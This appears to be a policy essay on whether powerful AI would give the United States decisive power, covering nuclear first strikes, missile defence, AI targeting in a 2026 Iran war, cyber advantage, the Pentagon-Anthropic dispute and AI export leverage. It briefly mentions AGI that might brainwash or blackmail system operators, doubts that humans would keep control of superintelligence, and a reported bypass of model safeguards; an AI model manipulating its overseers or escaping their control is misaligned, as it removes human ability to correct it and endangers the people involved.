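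An attacker would also struggle to test its malware. It could practise on a copy of the enemy's network, but the copy would be only as accurate as its intelligence on the network's design, which is closely guarded. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of a war. Even if the malware worked, the enemy could eventually repair its systems, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons while they were cut off. AI-assisted hacking is therefore more likely to support a disarming strike than to replace one.

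Fearon admits that he has no answer if AGI can brainwash or blackmail the people who operate the system, though he considers this kind of mind control fanciful. He adds that a state facing an enemy with such powers might have even worse problems than losing its nuclear deterrent. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't show that deterrence would survive. An AI that could reliably control a rival's officers would make the strongest version of the claim true, even if it couldn't find any of the rival's submarines.

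### Near-perfect missile defence

A defence against a full Russian attack would have to track hundreds of missiles moving at up to 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit every warhead within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

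A defence that would fail against a whole arsenal could be very dangerous in combination with a successful first strike, because it would face fewer warheads. In the earlier example with independent odds, 1 percent of the 200 launchers survived on average. If each carried one warhead and interceptors stopped 90 percent of the warheads launched, the chance that none got through would rise from 13 percent to about 82 percent.

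Pimpale argues that AI could make such a defence affordable. Affordability depends mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side has to spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends and loses the competition. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research will cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the leading country, while its rivals' costs stay the same. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States studied in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles.

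A tenfold cut in interceptor costs would not give defence a cost advantage, because it would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Pimpale's example of a winning defence uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would take a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale's evidence suggests that even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on production, including materials, components and physical labour. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 percent of production costs.

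Pimpale replies that components cost far more than their materials. A device used to determine which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. AI could greatly reduce that difference, and robots could lower production costs further. The defence could therefore gain a cost advantage, but this would require much more than cheap engineering.

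The attacker also doesn't have to add a complete missile for each new interceptor, since it can add decoys that cost much less. It can use manoeuvring hypersonic weapons or approach from an unexpected direction. Better AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would need reliable data about them, and rivals could make their missile tests misleading.

Stopping every missile would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. A desperate country could also hide small nuclear devices on enemy territory in advance. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have failed to stop despite great effort. AI might get much better at finding smuggled weapons, but the defender would again need to find all of them.

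Another obstacle is that rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond before the system was finished. The strongest evidence for Pimpale's view would be a test in which interceptors destroyed a large salvo with unfamiliar decoys and cost less than the salvo.

### Where Fearon's case is weakest

Fearon's argument is strong against any specific plan for disarming Russia or China, but superintelligence might find a method that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. People may be no better at guessing how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are at guessing how humans could defeat them.

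This is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it doesn't justify a high one, because the same unknown inventions could protect nuclear weapons as well as threaten them. The objection is strongest if one country has superintelligence and no rival has anything close to it, and weaker if China is only months behind, since Chinese AI could then look for countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that people would remain in control of such a system. If they lost control, the advantage would not belong to the United States.

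China has about 620 warheads and Russia about 4,400, so better American targeting would make China's arsenal vulnerable before Russia's. North Korea's might become vulnerable even sooner. The United States could therefore gain a serious advantage over one nuclear rival but not all of them. That would matter greatly in a crisis over Taiwan, but it would not amount to world domination while Russia could still retaliate.

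China is already working to improve early warning, rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces, according to a government document described by the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon thinks China is making progress towards being able to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. That ability would make a first strike less attractive even if American forces knew where every silo was, though it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

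The most important objection is that coercion may not require a perfect strike. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academic strategists hold that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons would not help much, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But US policy has long favoured damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy could do, even if some weapons get through. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

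By the warhead estimates above, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of each stockpile would leave China with about 62 warheads and Russia with about 440. Not all of these would be ready to use, but few leaders would accept the risk of retaliation on either scale. At 99 percent, China would have about six left and Russia 44. If the United States also had a good missile defence, its president might believe the country could survive Chinese retaliation, though with terrible losses.

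In Fearon's comparison with an auction, a side that expects to lose less in a nuclear war can bid higher. Damage limitation could therefore give the United States more bargaining power without making it invulnerable. How much more would depend on the issue. Chinese leaders fighting for the survival of their government would probably still outbid an American president who wanted to overthrow it, but they might give way over something less important.

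More accurate weapons could also make a first strike seem less horrific. Pimpale cites work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on low-yield warheads that would cause little fallout, and suggests that such an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could weaken the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons, but it would not reduce the number of Americans who would die if the strike failed.

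### Fear and speed

Countries may react to the possibility of a first strike long before anyone can carry one out. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's *Foreign Affairs* article, notes that states worried about AI attacks on their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch, give lower-ranking officers authority to fire, or drive their mobile launchers faster. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident.

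Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states confident in their second strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If so, talk of an American breakthrough could make Russia and China more willing to automate early warning or launch decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But governments have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means in practice, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out.

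Frightened rivals might also fire early in a crisis or attack American AI projects. An American advantage that alarmed them without fully disarming them could therefore leave the United States less safe.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but they are much less certain if AI improves very quickly. The outcome depends on whether the leading country can turn better AI into better weapons and sensors faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, a rival's previously secure second strike may temporarily become vulnerable. Armed forces usually take years to test new technology and change their plans, which slows both attacker and defender, though some of the defender's countermeasures, such as nets and dummy trucks, need little preparation.

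The most dangerous advance might be a sudden improvement in how American AI analyses data from existing sensors. A rival would notice new satellites and underwater sensors, but not better analysis. This is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months in AI to affect the nuclear balance, because it avoids the long delay of building new hardware. Better analysis could help find mobile launchers sooner than it helps find submarines, since satellites already photograph the roads that launchers use but no sensor network covers the whole ocean.

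Outsiders would probably never see direct proof of a breakthrough that defeated nuclear deterrence, because publishing it would tell rivals what to fix. But they could watch whether Russia and China rush to disperse launchers, build decoys or delegate launch authority. Such a rush would suggest that their governments had lost confidence in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but a mistaken belief in a breakthrough could also cause it.

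## What AI changes in conventional and cyber conflict

If nuclear deterrence holds, AI could still help the United States win or prevent wars that stay below the nuclear threshold. Most of the American interests that China could threaten would be contested in such wars, above all Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize or protect territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russian advances. But he also lists Taiwan among the disputes that nuclear powers might care about enough to risk escalation, so a conventional advantage there might not settle the outcome.

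### From an idea to a fielded force

AI can help with most of what armed forces do, but much of the work around it stays slow.

| Task | How AI can help | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and proposes targets | Checking the targets and building enough weapons to hit them |
| Drones | Lets them navigate and recognise targets when jamming cuts off the pilot | Building them in quantity and training units to use them |
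| Logistics | Predicts which fuel, parts and ammunition units will need | Moving supplies by ship, aircraft and truck |
| Planning | Compares many plans and simulates the enemy's responses | Rehearsing the plan and agreeing on it with allies |
| Weapons production | Speeds up design and finds faults on the production line | Building factories, finding suppliers and testing weapons |

Fearon points out that even if AI produced a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the swarms, often while their branches disagreed. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. He thinks success at this depends more on government and society than on AI.

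This delay can cancel a short lead in AI. If the United States thought of a weapon six months before China but took three years longer to field it, China would have the weapon two and a half years earlier. New software for existing weapons is the main exception.

### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting and command platform that runs on Palantir software. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Post, as cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After the first day, they therefore averaged about 400 targets a day, less than half the opening pace.

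These figures count strikes, not the damage they did, and they don't show how many targets the same forces would have hit without AI. Planners had probably prepared some of the opening day's targets long in advance.

The war has gone less well than one would expect from the numbers. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

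Iran is much weaker than China and has no nuclear weapons, so this is a warning to anyone who expects faster targeting to bring political control. It is less discouraging for the defence of Taiwan, which would mainly require sinking enough of an invasion fleet. The number of targets hit is a much better measure of success at that task.

Faster targeting can also spread mistakes faster. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so AI's share of the blame is uncertain. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous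 warfare. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased during earlier American use of AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is evidence against the common claim that AI makes strikes more careful, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

Both sides used American commercial models. Sunil (2026), in *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, reports that the Pentagon confirmed xAI's model Grok had supported targeting, and that officials linked it to 2,000 missiles fired at Iran. Anthropic disclosed that someone linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). Even if the attempt failed, it shows that an American lead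 in models doesn't automatically keep those models from America's enemies.

For Taiwan, the most important lesson may be about ammunition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the American arsenal is now too depleted to deter a Chinese attack on the island. AI that finds targets faster than factories can replace missiles brings on such a shortage sooner.

### When more investment helps the attacker

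The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One way to measure it is by how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can change when both sides invest more, even if their relative investment stays the same. Many writers instead treat it as fixed for a given technology.

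Their clearest example concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have

S = A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. With ten flaws, if each side finds two, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker keeps 1.6 on average. If each finds five, the attacker keeps 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

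Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. An attacker can mass its troops at a few points, while a defender that doesn't know where the attack will come must spread out. As armies grow, attackers can at first make larger breakthroughs. But only so many troops can fight usefully in one place, so a large enough defending army can hold the whole front.

In missile attacks on a ship, by contrast, the number of hits keeps rising as the attacker fires more missiles. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 80 percent of the time, a fifth of the missiles get through, however many are fired. The defender could prevent this only by launching so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way.

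The table applies the three models to equal investment on both sides. In the invasion model, the front has ten points, one unit is the largest force that can fight at a point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through.

| Units invested by each side | Invading units that break through | Zero-days the attacker keeps | Missiles that hit the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
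| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

AI lets both attackers and defenders do more at low cost, such as searching code for vulnerabilities or flying drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think large drone swarms will help attackers at first. Even larger swarms could later help defenders, but only if defending drones can fill the airspace around a target. This is more plausible for drones than for interceptor missiles, because drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, but it is far from certain.

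The models leave out a lot, including repeated attacks and new flaws that programmers add while fixing old ones, but they still give good reason to distrust any forecast that AI simply "favours offence". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that the phrase can refer to the temptation to attack, the damage an attack does or the effort it takes, and AI need not change all three in the same direction.

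### Taiwan

Fearon expects better targeting to favour defenders on land. Attackers have to cross open ground, where sensors can detect them, while defenders can stay hidden. More sophisticated mines, which defenders could control remotely, would add to the danger for attackers. Attackers could use AI to find and suppress defenders' guns, but Fearon sees no reason why AI would help them do this more than it would help defenders fire on advancing troops.

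An invasion of Taiwan would expose the attacker even more, because its ships would have to cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. AI that tracked every ship could also make it much harder to deceive the defender about where the attacker would land. Such deception was part of the reason the Allies succeeded in Normandy in 1944. Without it, the defender would have fewer points to cover, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms.

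If this is right, AI could help the United States protect Taiwan even if China's AI were equally good, because Chinese ships would still be exposed. That would do more to preserve the present balance of power than to shift it toward the United States.

The same technology would threaten American forces on their way to help. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already endanger American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and that better targeting could help China disable them early in a war. Judging by the missile model, large salvos would be especially hard to stop. Fearon proposes dispersing missiles among submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but that takes time, so much depends on which side adapts first.

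China is also preparing in ways that have little to do with AI. According to *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart 2026), it has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. But its troops lack recent combat experience. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026) is named after a Chinese phrase for this problem and has a chapter on exploiting the Chinese military's weaknesses.

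China's most likely strategy against Taiwan is a blockade rather than an invasion, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. In a blockade, American leaders would probably limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines, because a machine's mistake could start a larger war. Better AI would be of limited use if leaders didn't allow it to fire.

### Numbers against quality

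American forces have long relied on small numbers of very good weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) recommends using AI to support mass and deception instead. Part of the case rests on Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number.

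ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a report's example of 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, and they win with about 300 left. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

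The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the fight and fire at any enemy. Cheap drones usually have short ranges, so the United States would have to base many of them in or near Taiwan before a war. The Belfer Center also expects better counter-drone technology to make cheap semi-autonomous weapons less effective.

If AI makes numbers matter more in war, that could easily favour China, which has the larger manufacturing industry. The RAND researchers think the advantage may go to whichever side reorganises its forces best, and they do not assume this will be the United States.

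### Chang's thesis on chips and autonomous weapons

Some evidence points toward a lasting American advantage. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, Chang (2021) used supply-chain data to compare how well the two countries could use AI-enabled autonomous weapons in a conventional war. He concluded that the United States would "almost certainly" exploit such weapons better for at least ten years, because it and its allies control the production of advanced AI chips. He judged that if China responded by taking chips from its civilian economy or using older ones, it would probably fail for technical reasons.

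The finding applies only if autonomous weapons prove decisive, which the thesis does not predict. It also depends on the weapons needing advanced chips. Systems that coordinate a whole battle probably do, but a small drone that only has to recognise a ship may work with much less advanced ones.

Chang finished the thesis in June 2021, so ten years from then is 2031. American chip controls have since become much stricter overall, which supports his argument, but China has found ways around them and is building its own chip industry. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing has told data centres to buy over half of their chips from Chinese producers, though this is not evidence that those chips are good. If China fielded large numbers of effective autonomous weapons with its own chips before 2031, that would be strong evidence against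 Chang's conclusion.

He also rejects the idea that China's vast data on its citizens will let it overtake the United States militarily. In *Benjamin Chang*, an MIT profile from his student days, he argues that American forces have far more useful data, from satellites and deep-ocean sensors they first built to watch the Soviet Union. A separate essay in the thesis simulates nuclear war and finds that, with AI, American warheads would have to cover 10 to 100 times less area to destroy China's mobile launchers.

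### A temporary advantage in cyberspace

Cyberattacks can make any complex military operation less predictable. When a radar fails, its operators may not know whether the enemy caused the fault. Fearon thinks this could make war slightly less likely if both sides were equally vulnerable, since neither could trust its own plan.

A one-sided advantage would be far more dangerous. Fearon imagines AI that removes every enemy intrusion from one country's networks while disabling the enemy's sensors and communications. That country could then use its ordinary ships, aircraft and missiles much more effectively for a short time. For example, if Chinese missile crews lost their satellite and radar data for two weeks, American ships could approach Taiwan at much lower risk. If China had the advantage, it could blind American forces while its fleet crossed the strait. Fearon doesn't know whether such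 an attack is realistic, or whether the victim would notice the preparations and adapt.

Published tests suggest that the United States has this kind of advantage. But Chinese models are only about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the United States would benefit in a crisis over Taiwan only if it occurred at the right moment. Military networks differ from test networks, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller.

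Defenders can use the same models. The Firefox developers' success with Claude Mythos suggests that a well-run software project could eventually find most of its flaws, the point at which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model begins to favour defence. Defenders also benefit if AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever uses them. The RAND report also predicts that AI will write safer code from the start, though an attacker who took over a defender's AI could gain access to the whole network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws can equally help attackers.

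However, many organisations will adapt slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that defenders have a long-run advantage only if they invest. Armed forces depend on civilian ports, railways and power companies, so China could delay American reinforcements by hacking those organisations, without breaking into any military system.

A laboratory's discovery in cryptography can create an advantage, and publishing the discovery starts to end it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's findings on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The findings included a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the new American encryption standards but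 was likely to improve. By publishing, Anthropic gave up any chance of using the attack secretly and gave defenders time to prepare.

That same week, American officials urged a faster move away from older encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anyone who knows of such a discovery can exploit it only until others change their systems, and a public warning to switch also alerts rivals. But new encryption can't protect messages an enemy has already recorded, so even a brief lead could expose years of old secrets.

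## Who can use the most capable AI

The attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published was an American discovery, but it gave the US government no capability unknown to its rivals. AI adds to a state's power only as far as the state, or someone acting in its interest, can use it. A country that controls other countries' access to AI may also be able to influence them, but it loses that influence if they can get something nearly as good for free.

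### What Washington can get from American companies

Private companies own the best AI models, whereas governments built and owned the nuclear weapons of the Cold War. Segal puts US government spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3 percent of what American companies invested in AI in 2024. The companies also know their models' strengths and weaknesses better than any government agency does, and they write the terms of use.

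At the start of 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI. All four had changed their positions within a year, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026). Since then, the debate has mostly been about the terms on which militaries can use it.

The biggest dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked to renegotiate its contract with Anthropic so that it could use the company's Claude models for any lawful military purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine* that the government had never before applied that label to an American company.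 The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude to support it.

Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth argued that a restricted model could endanger military operations. The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

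In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

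So far the dispute has probably done little to reduce US military power, because the Pentagon has other suppliers. It used xAI's Grok in the Iran war, and OpenAI's best model is about as good as Anthropic's on general tests. But people who make the strongest version of the claim that powerful AI would favor the United States often imagine one developer pulling far ahead through an intelligence explosion. Other companies' models would then be poor substitutes, and the leading developer could deny the government the advantage altogether by refusing to cooperate.

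The government could try to force such a company to comply, but that might take too long. The Anthropic case was still unresolved almost nine months after Hegseth's announcement, and most estimates of the American lead over China are shorter than that. A president would probably get faster compliance during a war.

The government can more easily stop people from using a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including American businesses and researchers. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

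The trigger was a report from Amazon's security researchers that they had found a way around the models' safeguards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) objects that the government had no standard process for checking such a report or choosing a proportionate response, and wants Congress to create an agency to do both. The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law clearly covers sending software abroad, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country.

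American AI and American state power are therefore different things. A count of American models or chips includes systems that the government has banned itself from buying, systems whose owners forbid some military uses, and systems that no official has seen. Segal counts the Chinese Communist Party's firmer command over its companies among China's advantages. That may be true, but by Ding's measure China is worse than the United States at sharing technology between civilian and military organisations, so command over companies doesn't guarantee that the state will use their technology well.

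Contracts that give US agencies early access to unreleased models would be better evidence that powerful AI would shift power toward the United States, provided both sides still honour the terms after a serious disagreement.

### Selling and withholding AI abroad

The scholars Henry Farrell and Abe Newman call it weaponised interdependence when a state turns a centralised network that others rely on into a tool of coercion. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) gives the example of American use of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

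In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford doctoral candidate Lisa Klaassen and the former Google head Eric Schmidt argued that the United States and China have each built a new kind of empire, according to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026). Leading AI requires scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, so a few companies in the two countries control it and everyone else depends on them. They compare this with 19th-century Britain, whose power rested less on territory than on coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and the City of London. According to the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the centre of an AI empire can likewise turn the supply of chips, minerals or models on and off as it needs.

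The comparison with the Suez Canal works well for chips and for models that run on American servers, but poorly for open-weight models, which people can download and copy. The essay also warns that empires usually fail by exhausting themselves, and that a great power will struggle to pay for technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare all at once. If that is right, the cost of staying ahead in AI could weaken the leading country.

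*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) explains why dependence on AI differs from dependence on oil or weapons. A country can store oil and keep the fighter jets it has bought, but it can't stockpile answers from a model that runs on someone else's computers. If the supplier stops the service, the customer has no reserve to fall back on. Running a foreign model in a local data centre offers only limited protection, because the model soon falls behind without updates and the chips eventually need replacing.

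They also think a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function. Most of the leverage that AI might give the United States is therefore still in the future, and it will come only if other countries build AI into essential services and choose American AI when they do.

In July 2025, the Trump administration created the American AI Exports Program by executive order to promote packages of American chips, cloud services and models abroad. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) supports exporting advanced compute to the world but not to China. The administration's Pax Silica initiative gives partners access to American technology in return for help with the chip supply chain. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

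Washington has also used access to pressure friendly governments. In December 2025 it reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food standards. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, which Reuters reported on in August 2026. The draft, which may never have been sent, said that signing up to Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a purely European and Japanese project.

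Such pressure could push buyers away, and Segal warns that politicising relations with AI companies could make foreign partners distrust American technology. There is little sign so far that buyers are leaving in large numbers. The European Union joined Pax Silica in late June, the same month that the American government's order cut off European users' access to Fable 5. Mistrust may show up later, when governments' current contracts expire and they sign new ones.

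### Can other countries make their own?

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies for what they call middle powers, countries with money and capable governments but not enough scale to build frontier AI. Britain is aligning closely with the United States. Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia are hedging by seeking investment from both Washington and Beijing. France says it wants sovereignty, meaning AI it controls itself, but it lacks the energy, compute and talent to reach the frontier.

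*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources, and suggests a similar ratio for frontier models. A country that uses ten units of computing power and controls two of them would score 0.2. The paper compares AI with air power. A country can buy excellent foreign fighters or fly from an ally's airfield, but the seller can then cut off spare parts, and the ally can close the runway.

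The score depends heavily on what counts as a country's own. Japan's Noetra project, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is building Japanese models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still restrict the supply of replacements. The measure also treats a country as a single unit, so the United States would score close to 1 even though its government is in court with one of its leading developers.

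Money is the main obstacle to matching American AI. The European Commission is offering up to €10 billion in public funds for as many as seven large AI computing centres, and hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. By comparison, Brookings notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. South Korea has done well with much less money. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but its best models are still behind.

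Most middle powers would do better to concentrate on using AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies is the one race in which these countries can compete and even lead. Brookings recommends that they pool expensive work such as large training runs, and specialise in AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price.

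American AI companies also depend on other countries for essential supplies, including European lithography machines and optics, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. If the United States cut off one of these suppliers, it could damage its own AI industry. It therefore has the most leverage over countries that supply nothing essential, which are often not the countries whose help would matter most against China. Watt, a commentator on European economics, criticises the Ferguson essay for barely mentioning Europe and asks whether Europe can keep enough chokepoints of its own to make its dependence safe.

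### Free Chinese models

Buyers can also use Chinese open-weight models. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* says Chinese laboratories have become the world's dominant publishers of such models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says the models are growing in popularity worldwide as free alternatives to closed American ones.

It is hard to say how popular downloadable Chinese models are in each country. A company that hosts a model can count its users, but a downloaded model may run for years on a private server without anyone reporting it. One download may also serve a single student or a whole ministry. Figures for hosted services therefore tend to understate Chinese influence. Download counts may overstate it, since many people try a model once and never use it again.

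One adaptation shows why these models appeal to countries that American companies serve poorly. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages, without needing a Chinese company to do the work. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi emphasised equal access over frontier development. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) concludes that countries like India want assured access without the risks of depending on foreigners. A free model that runs on local machines comes closer to this than a hosted American one, even if it performs somewhat worse.

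China doesn't gain the kind of control that the United States loses, because a Chinese company can't switch off a model that is already on someone else's server. It can stop publishing new models, and it can shape its models' answers on topics such as Taiwan. It may also win later customers for Chinese cloud services and chips. These advantages are real but weaker than the power to cut off a hospital's software overnight.

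### An ally's choice

Suppose an American ally wants AI for its tax office, hospitals and ministries. It can use an American model that runs on American servers and that the US government can restrict, or a free Chinese model that is slightly weaker but runs on the ally's own machines.

Let *a* be how much more the American model is worth to the ally each year, after paying for it, and let *s* be the cost of switching in a hurry if Washington cuts off access. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is *p*, and a cut-off costs the ally the whole year's advantage, the American model is the better choice on average when

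a × (1 − p) > s × p

which means that *p* must be lower than a ÷ (a + s). The table uses invented values.

| Situation | a | s | Highest risk of a cut-off the ally should accept | Cost to the ally of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model slightly better | 10 | 40 | 20% | 50 |
| Chinese model catches up halfway | 5 | 40 | 11% | 45 |
| American model much better | 30 | 40 | 43% | 70 |
| American model slightly better, with a tested Chinese backup | 10 | 10 | 50% | 20 |

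The last column is a rough measure of American leverage, since the ally should be willing to make any concession that harms it less than a cut-off would. In the first case, Washington could demand quite a lot. But every threat makes another seem more likely, and once the ally puts the yearly risk above 20 percent, it should switch to the Chinese model, and the leverage the United States gets from its own model would fall from 50 to zero.

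An ally with a tested backup is more willing to buy American AI, because a cut-off would hurt it less. The backup also reduces American leverage by more than half, so the policy that sells the most American AI does not give Washington the most power over its customers. Brookings recommends that middle powers keep open-weight models as this kind of backup.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while the capability gap is large enough to make access valuable. Washington narrows that gap if it gives allies only a weakened version of the best American model. An ally may see no advantage in that version over a free Chinese model, even if American companies' internal models are a year ahead.

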